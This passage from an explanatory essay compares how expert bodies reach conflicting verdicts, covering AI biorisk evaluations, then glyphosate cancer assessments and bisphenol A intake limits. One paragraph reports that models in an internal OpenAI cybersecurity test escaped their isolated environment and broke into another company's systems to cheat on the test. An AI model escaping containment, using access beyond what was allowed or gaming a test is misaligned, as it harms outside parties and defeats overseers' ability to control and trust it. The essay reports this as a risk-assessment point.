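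Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's warning that a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the two claims concern different stages of the argument. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but not that an attacker could turn the answers into a weapon. A low score is reassuring about that risk only if the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out what the model knows.

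People who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much more likely raise two main objections to this evidence. Laboratory work requires manual skills that people learn by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. In the invented example, they expect the later steps to stay at 10% however good the plan becomes. Ho and Berg accepted that existing tests did not answer these objections, but did not think them decisive. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories.

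The evaluations that were not benchmarks were often too poorly described to interpret. In one trial, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who used only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would seem to be

5 × 25% = 125%.

This makes sense only if participants could score more than 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range.

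Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons, but they could not rule it out, and they considered Anthropic largely justified in having strengthened its safeguards as a precaution. They expected laboratory trials to provide better but not conclusive evidence. Such a trial can overestimate the danger if it gives participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or underestimate it if real attackers have more time and determination than the participants. Hong and colleagues have since carried out such a trial.

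### The case for each framing

The best reason to base decisions on capability is that nobody knows how many people attempt attacks. Those who do so hide it, and successes are rare. Even a long period without an attack provides little information. In the invented example before the AI model arrives, 1,000 attempts a year at a 0.01% chance each would produce one expected success in ten years. The probability of seeing none in that time would be

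(1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

With only 10 attempts a year, the chance of a decade without an attack would be about 99%. Such a decade would be unsurprising in either case, even though one case has a hundred times as many attackers as the other. Developers can at least test a model's abilities before they release it.

The argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Google warns that releasing them may let people remove any safeguards and use any dangerous abilities the model has. A low estimate of the number of attackers is a poor basis for deciding to publish them, because the developer cannot recall the copies if the estimate proves wrong.

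The main argument for judging risk is that restrictions should be proportionate to it. Cyber abilities that help attackers also help defenders, and a company that withheld every model above a threshold would deprive both. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that even its partial limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. As an example of what such work can achieve, Musheno describes a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

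A capability finding also exaggerates the danger if it doesn't account for what people could already do without the model. A model that answers every question in a microbiology textbook may have dangerous knowledge, but people could already get that knowledge from the textbook. Risk estimates are more useful for models that a developer runs on its own computers than for models with published weights, because the developer can restrict access if it discovers, before someone causes serious harm, that its estimate was too low.

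### Where the comparison with chemicals weakens

JECFA could base its limit for aspartame on a dose that did not harm rats, but AI has no equivalent of a dose. A hundred million people could ask a model for recipes and homework help without adding to the danger, while one conversation with a capable attacker might matter a great deal. EPA's straight-line model of risk and dose for carcinogens is a closer match, because the expected number of successful attacks also rises in proportion to the number of attempts. But the slope would depend on who was making the attempts, and no developer can establish it by experiment.

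An AI model's abilities can also change after testing. Aspartame is the same molecule it was in the 1980s, but GPT-4 Turbo became far better at exploiting security flaws once researchers built better software around it.

People also respond to AI models and their safeguards in ways that consumers of sweetener do not. Nobody who drinks diet cola is trying to defeat JECFA's limit. Attackers look for ways round a model's restrictions, and can move to a less protected model when they fail. A capable model may even encourage more people to try. If the invented model raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year as well as tripling the chance of success, it would add

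(20 × 0.0003) − (10 × 0.0001) = 0.005 expected successes a year,

two and a half times the earlier estimate of 0.002. Defenders adapt as well. Google recommends only moderate security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because it expects automated defences to improve in response to a theft.

With AI, exposure can begin before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. A risk assessment that counted only the models' outside users would have missed this exposure.

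## List the evidence each body admitted and how it counted it: glyphosate

When two expert bodies have answered the same question and still disagree, the next step is to compare which studies each one admitted and how much weight it gave them. In the dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, the bodies differed on both.

US farmers applied about 280 million pounds of glyphosate a year between 2012 and 2018, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the US National Institutes of Health. The cancer at issue is mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which starts in white blood cells. These are the main verdicts:

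| Body | Date | Verdict | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | March 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |
| EFSA | November 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | Hazard, then risk |
| Pesticide panel of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization | 2016 | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet | Risk |
| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | March 2017, repeated in 2022 and 2026 | Does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen | Hazard |
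| EPA | December 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Mainly risk, by its own account |

### The hazard-and-risk explanation

EFSA and ECHA both judged hazard, as IARC did, and EPA's *Glyphosate* web page lists them among the authorities that agree with EPA. This doesn't fit the common explanation for the conflict, which the page also gives, that IARC judged hazard and the regulators judged risk.

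Ryan and Rasenberg's *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (2023) describes a two-step European procedure in which ECHA's committee judges the hazard and EFSA then judges the risk. The committee first ruled on glyphosate in March 2017, when it compared the evidence with the EU's classification criteria and found no grounds for a cancer classification (IFT, *European Chemicals Agency Concludes Glyphosate Is Not a Carcinogen*). In May 2022 ECHA again found none, though it kept the warnings about eye damage and harm to aquatic life (ECHA, 2022).

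The EU's criteria also define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence much as IARC's do. IARC and ECHA would still disagree even if each answered the other's question.

The EU doesn't seem to be generally more lenient than IARC. By 2017, the two had classified 53 of the same pesticides. They agreed on about half, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11.

The explanation fits EPA better, since its 2017 assessment estimated how much glyphosate people encounter in food and drinking water, at home and on farms. It also fits the WHO panel, which found that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats but could not rule out that it does in mice at very high doses. The panel still considered a cancer risk from food unlikely, because people eat much smaller amounts.

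### What each body had in its file

For human evidence, IARC and the EU assessors read the same published research on farmers, so any disagreement about it is over how much weight it deserves.

The bodies reviewed only partly overlapping sets of animal studies. Regulators require companies to test pesticides on rodents, and companies seldom publish the results. Only one published study had tested whether pure glyphosate causes cancer in rats, and it found no significant increase in cancer. IARC admits only public information, so it took six company experiments (two in mice and four in rats) from summaries published by EPA in 1993 and the WHO panel in 2004. The EU assessors had the full reports of those experiments, plus five more company studies that they considered valid.

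The animal findings behind IARC's "probably carcinogenic" classification come from company-funded experiments, so it is misleading to say that IARC relied on independent science and the regulators on industry science.

Each rule for admitting evidence has a drawback. IARC's working group could recalculate the statistics from the summaries, but it had less detail about how sick the animals were, which turned out to matter. The EU assessors had that detail, but outsiders could not check how they used it. Portier, Armstrong and colleagues objected in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, a 2016 commentary with 94 authors, that the EU's background report named no authors and blacked out almost all its references, even those to published papers.

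### Benbrook's count of genotoxicity tests

The evidence that EPA and IARC used differed most on genotoxicity, damage to DNA that can lead to cancer. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the tests each agency used. Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people who sued over Roundup and lymphoma.

According to the campaign site GMWatch, EPA relied on unpublished industry tests, 99% of which were negative for genotoxicity, while IARC relied on published tests, 74% of which were positive.

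Two other groups critical of pesticides give figures that help to show how little the files overlapped. According to EWG's *EPA Ignored Scientific Research Showing Monsanto’s Glyphosate Causes Cancer*, IARC reviewed 118 tests and EPA included fewer than half of them. Texas Organic Research Center's *Glyphosate* adds that EPA cited 109 tests that were not in IARC's report, 87% of them studies done for regulators. Together the two files held

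118 + 109 = 227 tests,

of which fewer than 59, or about a quarter, were in both. On this subject, the two bodies were hardly reading the same evidence at all.

The gap between 99% negative results in company tests and 74% positive results in published tests may reflect bias by the companies, which have an interest in negative results. But journals tend to prefer positive results, so the published tests may overstate the effect. The two sets of tests also often examined different things. Separating these explanations would require comparing company tests with independent tests of the same substance, in the same species, given in the same way.

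Portier and colleagues similarly argue that assessors should weigh each study of people by its quality instead of counting positive and negative results. This applies equally to a count that favours their side.

The EU assessors sorted the tests by type and gave most weight to those in living mammals. Researchers found no genetic damage in rodents fed glyphosate, even at 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The positive results came from injections into the abdomen, at doses near those that kill half the animals. Dying cells often have broken DNA, so these results are weak evidence of genetic damage at smaller doses. IARC listed positive results in five of 11 mammal studies but did not discuss this problem.

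IARC also had evidence of chromosome damage in people exposed to glyphosate and in human cells. Portier and colleagues complain that Germany's BfR, which prepared the EU's background report, omitted this evidence when explaining why it disagreed with IARC. They also reject the idea that a test deserves more weight because it follows official guidelines, since such a test can still be poorly designed.

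### Pure glyphosate, commercial products and who is exposed

Farmers spray glyphosate in products that also contain surfactants, soap-like ingredients that help the weedkiller stick to leaves and enter them. Some of these surfactants are far more toxic to cells than glyphosate. Polyethoxylated tallowamines, for example, are several orders of magnitude more toxic.

IARC considered glyphosate and its commercial products together, while the EU assessed glyphosate alone and left the assessment of each product to its member states. This can change the conclusion, because IARC's monograph reports many laboratory tests in which glyphosate had no effect and a product containing it did.

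The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) thinks that high-dose animal studies of pure glyphosate may not reflect what happens to people who spray a product containing other ingredients. It considers the studies relevant to the general population, who may get glyphosate or its breakdown products from food and water without those ingredients.

FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* reports that a journal editorial on Benbrook's paper drew the same distinction, saying EPA had concentrated on pure glyphosate in food and IARC on workers' exposure to the whole product. EPA's conclusion about genotoxicity is similarly limited. Benbrook quotes EPA as finding no convincing evidence that glyphosate causes mutations "via the oral route", which leaves out spray that workers inhale or absorb through the skin. However, EPA did assess the risks to farmworkers in 2017 and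 reported none of concern.

Both sides could be partly right if pure glyphosate is harmless but one of the surfactants slightly raises the risk of lymphoma. Rats fed pure glyphosate would then stay healthy, while farmers who sprayed the product for years would get lymphoma slightly more often. A regulator could keep glyphosate and ban the surfactant. But this would not vindicate IARC's verdict, because IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals that had eaten glyphosate itself.

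### Which statistical test to use on rodent tumours

The mouse studies are the hardest part of the dispute. IARC's working group found that kidney tumours in male mice became more common as the dose rose in one study, as did haemangiosarcomas (cancers of the blood vessels) in another. No single dose group in either study differed significantly from the untreated mice. The working group also gave weight to benign tumours in two rat studies. Together, these findings met IARC's criteria for sufficient evidence in animals.

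Whether the mouse results count as significant depends on the statistical test. An invented experiment shows how:

| Dose | Mice in group | Mice with a kidney tumour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Low | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 1 |
| High | 50 | 4 |

A pairwise comparison sets one dose group against the untreated group. The high-dose and untreated groups have 100 mice and four tumours between them. If the chemical does nothing, the chance that all four tumours occur in the high-dose group is

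(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%.

By convention, researchers call a result significant when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. This one just misses.

A trend test uses all four groups and asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. One simple version gives each tumour 0, 1, 2 or 3 points according to its dose group. The invented experiment scores

(1 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 14 points,

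out of a possible 15. If the five tumours had occurred at random among the 200 mice, the chance of scoring at least 14 would be about 0.5%. The same experiment is now highly significant.

Portier and colleagues argue that the trend test should have decided the matter. It is better at detecting effects on rare tumours, where each group has very few cases, and the EU's own guidance recommends it. They accuse the EU assessors of disregarding the trends because the weaker test found nothing.

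Scientists who took part in the EU assessment reply that statistical significance is only the first step. When they weighed the trends, they considered the lack of significant pairwise differences, whether other studies found the same tumours, whether both sexes got them and whether they appeared only at very high doses. Their classification rules require them to check all the available studies for consistency.

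Their strongest argument is about luck. Toxicologists examine dozens of tissues in both sexes and in many experiments. If they ran 500 trend tests on a harmless chemical, they could expect about

500 × 0.05 = 25

significant results. Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, reanalysed 13 rodent studies and found 37 significant tumour findings. That sounds like a lot, but the number means little without knowing how many tests Portier ran.

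Other statisticians have tried to allow for this. They calculated how often chance alone would produce as many significant trends as the glyphosate studies did, and got 8% or 12% depending on the method. When they counted only the most significant trends, they got 6% or 8%. They also found more evidence of tumours becoming rarer with dose than of tumours becoming more common, and concluded that there was no strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. They are right by the usual 5% rule, but results that chance would produce about one time in ten are weak grounds for confidence that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer in animals.

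### How the extra mouse studies counted

One might expect the company studies that IARC had not seen to settle the argument. Instead, each side thinks they support its own view.

Four of the valid studies used the same general strain of mouse, CD-1. IARC had seen two of these studies, and the EU assessors had all four. Portier and colleagues report that kidney tumours, haemangiosarcomas and malignant lymphomas each increased with dose in two of the four. They emphasise that the same tumours recurred in separate experiments, while the EU assessors emphasise that each increase was missing from half the studies and occurred only in males.

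Portier and colleagues also count a fifth study, in a different strain, in which kidney tumours increased. The EU assessors excluded it because they judged that the mice had probably caught a virus. Including it changes the kidney tumour count from two studies out of four to three out of five.

### Historical controls and very high doses

The EU assessors also compared the tumour counts with those in historical controls, which are untreated animals from earlier experiments. In the invented example, no untreated mouse had a kidney tumour, but suppose that untreated groups of 50 in earlier experiments had between zero and five. Four tumours in the high-dose group would then be within the normal range, and the absence of tumours in the untreated group might be due to chance.

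This check is sensible when the old mice resemble the new ones, because tumour rates vary with the strain, the laboratory, the decade and the pathologist who examines the tissue. Portier and colleagues found that the historical data cited in the EU's background report matched the glyphosate studies poorly. One study predated the data, another used a different substrain, and a third did not specify its substrain. The only study that used the same strain appeared more than ten years after the historical data.

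The EU assessors say they preferred each laboratory's own records from around the time of the study, and used them for lymphomas and haemangiosarcomas when the study reported them. Portier and colleagues saw that EFSA mentioned such records but could find no details of them. If the records are good, this objection is much weaker.

A range of results from untreated mice extends to the most extreme group recorded, so one unusual batch can hide a real effect for years.

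The two sides also disagree about whether the mice were ill. A dose high enough to poison an animal can damage its tissues, and tumours may grow as the tissue repairs itself. Such tumours show little about lower doses. The EU assessors say that the trends in two mouse studies appeared only well above 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, the recommended maximum for such studies, and that the mice had lost weight and had changes in the bladder and liver. Portier and colleagues say that a slight loss of weight does not make a dose excessive, and that the EU's background report describes no serious poisoning in the mouse studies. Whether the mice were ill is a question of fact, unlike how much weight to give a trend, and a pathologist with the full study reports could probably answer it.

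### Case-control studies and the one cohort study

The human evidence came mostly from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with a disease and similar people without it about their past exposure. This is a quick way to study an uncommon cancer, but people who are ill may remember their exposure differently from those who are not. Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording exposure before people fall ill, but they may take decades to produce enough cases.

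Several case-control studies found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma among people who had used glyphosate. The one cohort study available in 2015, the Agricultural Health Study in the United States, found no statistically significant difference, which is called a null result. Users had 1.1 times the risk of non-users, with a plausible range from 0.7 (30% lower) to 1.9 (90% higher). That range is too wide to show that there is no difference.

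The EU assessors gave more weight to the cohort study. Their background report rated every case-control study "not reliable", partly on the grounds that researchers had not assessed smoking, earlier illnesses or exposure to glyphosate. Portier and colleagues reply that most of the papers describe assessing these factors.

Portier and colleagues also point out that the cohort study had only 92 cases of lymphoma, compared with 650 in a pooled analysis of US case-control studies, and that half its participants had been followed for less than 6.7 years, which may be too short for lymphoma to develop. These are good reasons not to dismiss the other studies because of the cohort study, but the larger number of cases in the case-control studies does not correct for participants' faulty memories.

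IARC and the EU's experts differed less in how they described the human evidence than in their final classifications. IARC called the evidence "limited", and most of the EU's experts called it "very limited". BfR added that there was no unequivocal evidence of a clear and strong association. Portier and colleagues answer that BfR's statement rules out only "sufficient" evidence, which IARC had never claimed.

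How each body judged the mouse studies and the DNA evidence also affected how much weight it gave the studies of people. IARC had already found that glyphosate causes cancer in animals and can damage DNA, so a weak association with cancer in farmers seemed more believable. The EU assessors had rejected both findings, so they had less reason to believe the association.

In June 2022 a US appeals court threw out the human-health part of EPA's interim decision on glyphosate over the agency's handling of the human evidence. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2022), which defends glyphosate, quotes the court's criticism that EPA had discounted studies showing more lymphoma on the ground that "chance and/or bias" might explain the results. EPA withdrew the decision that September but kept its finding that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer.

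Researchers can also get different answers from human studies by choosing which users to look at. In 2019 five US scientists combined the existing studies but focused on the people with the highest exposure, where any effect on lymphoma risk should be easiest to see. GMWatch reports that they found a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in this group, and that three of them had sat on EPA's advisory panel on glyphosate. Any errors in the underlying studies would still affect the combined result.

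### The new rat study

In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, which also carried out the disputed aspartame experiments, published a large rat study of glyphosate. Henderson (2026), in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, reports that the rats received glyphosate through their mothers before birth and then in drinking water for two years. Several cancers, including leukaemia, became more common as the dose rose, and the researchers reported effects at intakes that the EU considers safe.

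On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee concluded that the study did not change its verdict, and it planned to publish its reasons within a few months. BfR had already said that the study's design made it hard to compare with earlier ones, and had asked for the raw data and a proper evaluation of the historical controls. The request is reasonable, and Portier and colleagues had asked BfR for much the same in 2016.

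### The three NIH analyses of November 2026

In late 2025 the US health department asked NIEHS to review the evidence on glyphosate. The department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous. NIEHS scientists began by writing down their methods. Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026), in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*, set the rules for animal studies. NIEHS's *Glyphosate Systematic Review Protocol* (2026) set them for human studies and identified eight publications from cohort studies and 23 from case-control studies.

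The scientists originally planned to grade the strength of the evidence, as IARC does. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page, they later decided to write journal articles instead and leave out the grading. The three papers they posted in November 2026 therefore contain no verdict directly comparable to IARC's "probably" or EPA's "not likely".

Commentators still drew conflicting verdicts from these studies. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) said the findings "mirrored" IARC's. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) emphasised the positive association with blood and lymph cancers. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) concluded that the same papers broadly agreed with EPA.

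The passages Health Nerd quotes fall between these readings. The animal review says the evidence suggests an association with cancer. The human review also finds a positive association, but says chance could explain it because different studies found different types of lymphoma. The overall summary says glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", and that the effects were generally small and not reproduced in every study.

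Health Nerd has a fair point about quality, since the NIEHS scientists rated two of the six lymphoma studies in one chart as high quality, and neither showed an association with glyphosate use. But a positive association that chance might explain is almost exactly what IARC means by "limited" evidence in humans, so the review of human studies is closer to IARC's position than Health Nerd allows. The summary's "may be" is weaker than IARC's "probably", however. The papers contain no new experiments, so they add only another judgement of the existing evidence.

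### EPA's reassessment

EPA is now repeating its assessment. In August 2026 it expected to finish by the end of the year, but Neeley (2026) reported in September, in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, that it was due in early 2027. The assessment will cover commercial products and occupational exposure as well as food, including residues from crops that farmers spray shortly before harvest.

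This should make EPA's file more like IARC's. EPA (2026) has published a list of the studies it found and asked the public for any it missed, preferably with the underlying data. The request for data may improve the assessment, but it could also disadvantage older independent studies whose authors no longer have the records. If EPA admits the studies of products and workers and again concludes that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, differences in the files will explain much less of its conflict with IARC, and the remaining disagreement would mostly be about how much weight to give the evidence.

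### A checklist for comparing two evidence files

The same comparison should work for AI evaluations. Apart from the example of METR and Anthropic, the AI cases below are analogies with glyphosate.

1. Sort the studies into those that both bodies used and those that only one used. METR and the public, for example, had different files on Anthropic.
2. Find out why each missing study is missing. A rule against unpublished work applies to every study, whatever it found. A decision that one study is unreliable needs a reason, which you can check.
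3. Write down exactly what the researchers tested. For glyphosate, this means the pure chemical or a product, and food, injection or spray. For an AI model, it means the version, the supporting software and whether the safeguards were on.
4. Group similar tests before counting results. A hundred negative tests of one thing do not contradict ten positive tests of another.
5. Check which statistical test each body used and how many results it looked at. A significant result is less impressive if it is the best of 500.
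6. Check the comparison group. Historical controls raise the same problem as scores from people who took an AI evaluation in an earlier year, with different tools or training.
7. See whether one judgement influenced another. If a body trusts the human studies because of the animal studies, an error about the animals counts twice.
8. Imagine that the bodies exchange files but keep their own rules. Portier and colleagues considered the extra company studies and still supported IARC. The EU assessors read the human studies that IARC had used and still disagreed with it. More studies of the same kind are therefore unlikely to end the dispute unless the two sides first agree on how to count them.

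## Trace a disagreement in numbers back to the choices behind it: bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the resin that lines food cans, and small amounts get into food. In April 2023, EFSA set a tolerable daily intake, its name for this kind of reference value, of 0.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. The same year, Germany's BfR derived a tolerable daily intake of 200 nanograms per kilogram, a thousand times higher.

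*Controversy on health‑based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) reports that European adults consumed roughly 100 to 400 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day and children 200 to 900. The adult range is 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's limit, but half to twice BfR's. The most exposed children consumed four and a half times BfR's limit.

These estimates rely mainly on data from 2008 to 2012, and intakes have probably fallen since. EFSA still concluded that bisphenol A in food was a health concern for all age groups, because the excess was so large. BfR wanted newer data before it judged the risk. The EU has since banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food.

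### How agencies derive a reference value

An agency first chooses an effect, usually the harm that appears at the lowest dose, since a limit that prevents this harm should prevent the others too.

It then finds the dose linked to that effect. For aspartame, JECFA took the highest dose at which rats stayed healthy. Agencies can also fit a curve to the results and calculate the benchmark dose, the dose that produces a change of a chosen size, such as 10%. To be cautious, they use the lower end of the plausible range for that dose.

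Next, the agency converts the animal's dose into a human one. Toxicologists compare how much of the chemical circulates in the blood, and for how long, after animals and people receive the same dose. If this internal exposure is ten times higher in people, a person needs only a tenth of the animal's dose to reach the same exposure, so the conversion factor is 0.1.

Finally, the agency divides by the uncertainty factors. If it has already converted the dose, it cuts the usual factor of 10 for differences between animals and people to 2.5, because that factor now only has to allow for the chance that human tissue is more sensitive. It keeps the factor of 10 for differences between people and can add further factors for gaps in the evidence.

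EFSA's previous value, from 2015, is a simple example. The UK's Committee on Toxicity, COT (2026), gives the figures. The effect was a change in the kidney weight of mice, and the benchmark dose was 8,960,000 nanograms per kilogram a day (the unit for all the doses that follow). With a conversion factor of 0.068 and a total uncertainty factor of 2.5 × 10 × 6 = 150, the limit was

8,960,000 × 0.068 / 150 ≈ 4,000 nanograms.

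### EFSA's calculation

In 2023 EFSA chose a different effect. In the study it relied on, pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing bisphenol A, and researchers counted Th17 cells, immune cells that take part in inflammation, in the spleens of their young. Among the female young, these made up about 1.2% of the cells counted when the mothers were untreated, 2.1% at a dose of 4,750 nanograms and 3.2% at 47,500.

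EFSA chose a 40% increase as its benchmark, based on how much Th17 counts vary among healthy people. The cautious estimate of the dose that causes such an increase was 530 nanograms. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA's full opinion, give a conversion factor of 0.0155 for mice:

530 × 0.0155 ≈ 8.2 nanograms.

The total uncertainty factor was 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 50, so the limit was

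8.2 / 50 = 0.164 nanograms,

which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

The extra factor of 2 came from expert judgement. EFSA's panel estimated a 57% to 73% probability that some relevant harm begins below 8.2 nanograms. It wanted a dose low enough to make the odds about even, and judged that halving it would be enough. The individual experts differed more widely than these averages suggest.

The new limit is 20,000 times lower than the one from 2015. Almost all of the drop came from the starting dose, which fell by a factor of about 17,000 when EFSA switched from effects on kidneys to effects on immune cells. The conversion factor fell by a factor of 4.4, after newer studies found more bisphenol A in people's blood than EFSA had assumed. The uncertainty factor became three times smaller, which partly offset these reductions.

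### BfR's calculation

BfR based its value on reduced sperm counts in adult rats. In the two studies it used, researchers fed rats bisphenol A through a tube for 60 or 90 days. One study gave a benchmark dose of 26,000 nanograms. The other found an effect at 500,000 nanograms but not at 50,000.

BfR then used a range of values for each uncertain step where EFSA had used a single number. Its conversion factor, for example, ran from 0.2 to 1.55. When it combined the ranges, the limit could plausibly lie anywhere between 140 and 39,000 nanograms according to one study, and between 200 and 78,000 according to the other. BfR took the average of the two lowest values:

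(140 + 200) / 2 = 170 nanograms,

or 200 after rounding. BfR considers this limit low enough to protect 99% of the population, with 95% confidence. Someone who knew only that BfR's limit was a thousand times higher than EFSA's might think that BfR had been careless, but it chose the cautious end of a very wide range.

### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

| Step | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
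| Effect | More Th17 cells in young mice | Fewer sperm in adult rats |
| Dose linked to the effect (nanograms) | 530 | 26,000 and 50,000 |
| Animal-to-human conversion factor | 0.0155 | 0.2 to 1.55 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Divide by 50 | Combine ranges, take the low end |
| Limit before rounding (nanograms) | 0.164 | 170 |

BfR's starting doses were 49 and 94 times higher than EFSA's. In the remaining steps, EFSA in effect divided its starting dose by about 3,200, while BfR divided one of its doses by about 190 and the other by 250. BfR's remaining steps therefore raised its limit by another factor of 17 or 13. Multiplied together, the two parts give

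49 × 17 ≈ 830 and 94 × 13 ≈ 1,220,

which are on either side of a thousand. Counted this way, the choice of effect explains more of the gap than everything after it.

The choice of effect looks even more important if BfR's rats go through EFSA's procedure. EFSA's conversion factor for rats is 0.1656, more than ten times its factor for mice:

26,000 × 0.1656 / 50 ≈ 86 nanograms.

This is over 500 times EFSA's limit and about half of BfR's, so nearly the whole gap comes from the switch to sperm counts in rats. Both calculations are correct. They differ because changing the effect also meant changing the animal, and with it the conversion factor. The earlier calculation counted the change in conversion factor among the remaining steps, while this one counts it as part of the choice of effect.

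BfR also objects to EFSA's conversion factor for mice. BfR says it comes from a study that measured blood levels in only one or two mice for an hour after the dose, while two other studies followed enough mice for 24 hours and got clearly different results. BfR thinks this one choice made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. BfR's factors in the table are 13 to 100 times larger than EFSA's, which is consistent with that estimate.

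Even if two agencies based their limits on the same effect, they could disagree about which studies of it to use. In *Drivers of divergent assessments of bisphenol-A hazards to semen quality*, Kortenkamp, Martin and colleagues (2023) calculated limits of 2.4 to 6.6 nanograms from the decline in semen quality. They emphasised studies of animals exposed in the womb, which EFSA and BfR had both set aside. BfR relied on data from adult rats. The paper's limits are 12 to 33 times higher than EFSA's and 30 to 83 times lower than BfR's. Kortenkamp, Martin and colleagues attribute the dispute mainly to BfR's refusal to accept the immune effect, but by their own figures, the choice of semen studies mattered at least as much.

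The evidence from exposure in the womb is mixed. COT describes one recent study in which male rats had less mobile sperm after exposure to only 400 nanograms, and another in which 25,000 nanograms had no effect on reproduction. The committee wanted more data before lowering the limit on these grounds.

### Whether a change in immune cells counts as harm

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also rejected EFSA's limit. The limit matters to EMA because bisphenol A can get into medicines from their packaging. The two agencies explained their differences in a joint report, EMA (2023), as EU law requires when agencies cannot agree.

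EMA accepted that bisphenol A had increased the number of Th17 cells in mice, but objected that no study had shown this increase making an animal or a person ill. Toxicologists call such a change an intermediate endpoint, as opposed to an apical endpoint such as asthma or infertility. EMA will base a limit on an intermediate endpoint only if there is direct evidence that it leads to disease. It also pointed to CLARITY-BPA, a large US research programme that found no harm to rats' immune systems at low doses.

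EFSA replied that the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse effect, which it uses, does not require an apical endpoint. It judged the overall evidence sufficient to link Th17 cells to inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma. CLARITY-BPA had not measured Th17 cells in mice, so EFSA did not think the study's results contradicted the finding. But EFSA conceded that Th17 cells do not directly cause the kind of allergy that EMA had asked about. It also had no data to calculate an uncertainty factor for the step from extra cells to illness.

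EFSA is right that a study cannot refute a change it didn't measure, but CLARITY-BPA is still relevant to EMA's question of whether the change does any harm. According to BfR, the researchers checked for more than 530 possible immune effects in rats that received up to 25 million nanograms from before birth until the age of two, and found nothing harmful. Mice might react differently from rats, but it is also uncertain whether people would react like mice.

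The mouse study also has weaknesses. The mice lived in polycarbonate cages and ate feed that nobody had tested for bisphenol A, so BfR thinks they received more of it than the researchers recorded. Leist and colleagues add that the raw data are not available and that nobody has independently confirmed the result. COT is less sceptical about the finding itself. It lists other mouse studies that found immune effects at about 5,000 to 50,000 nanograms, and it accepts that bisphenol A increases Th17 cells. But, like EMA, it found no good evidence that the increase leads to disease.

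Rejecting the Th17 result would not be enough to bring EFSA's limit close to BfR's. Lambré and colleagues report that effects on ovarian follicles, sperm motility and uric acid appeared at doses no more than seven times higher. With the same uncertainty factor, the limit would rise to at most

7 × 0.164 ≈ 1.1 nanograms,

still less than a hundredth of BfR's. EMA therefore had to dispute some of these effects as well. It argued that rodents can compensate for less mobile sperm, and that a single mouse study of ovarian follicles does not show that women would become less fertile.

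Many academic scientists side with EFSA. In *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024), vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues argue that regulators' standard tests, many of which chemical companies paid for, were designed for poisons and are unsuitable for chemicals that interfere with hormones. If they are right, finding no illness in a standard test is weaker evidence of safety than EMA and BfR suppose. But their argument does not show that having more Th17 cells is harmful.

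The FDA disagreed with BfR about bisphenol A's effect on sperm as well. In 2024 it reviewed the two rat studies BfR relied on together with two that found no effect. It considered the negative studies methodologically strong and the positive ones hard to compare, so it saw no reason to change its position that bisphenol A is safe at current exposures. COT called the FDA's review "clear and scientifically robust", yet in June 2026 it adopted BfR's limit, which relies on the two positive studies.

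### Rudén's comparison of 29 assessments

A dispute between a few agencies could be peculiar to one chemical or to the people involved. Rudén (2001), in *The Use and Evaluation of Primary Data*, examined 29 cancer assessments of trichloroethylene, a solvent used to remove grease from metal. Rudén placed their conclusions on a common index and compared the studies each assessor had selected. Both the conclusions and the selections differed.

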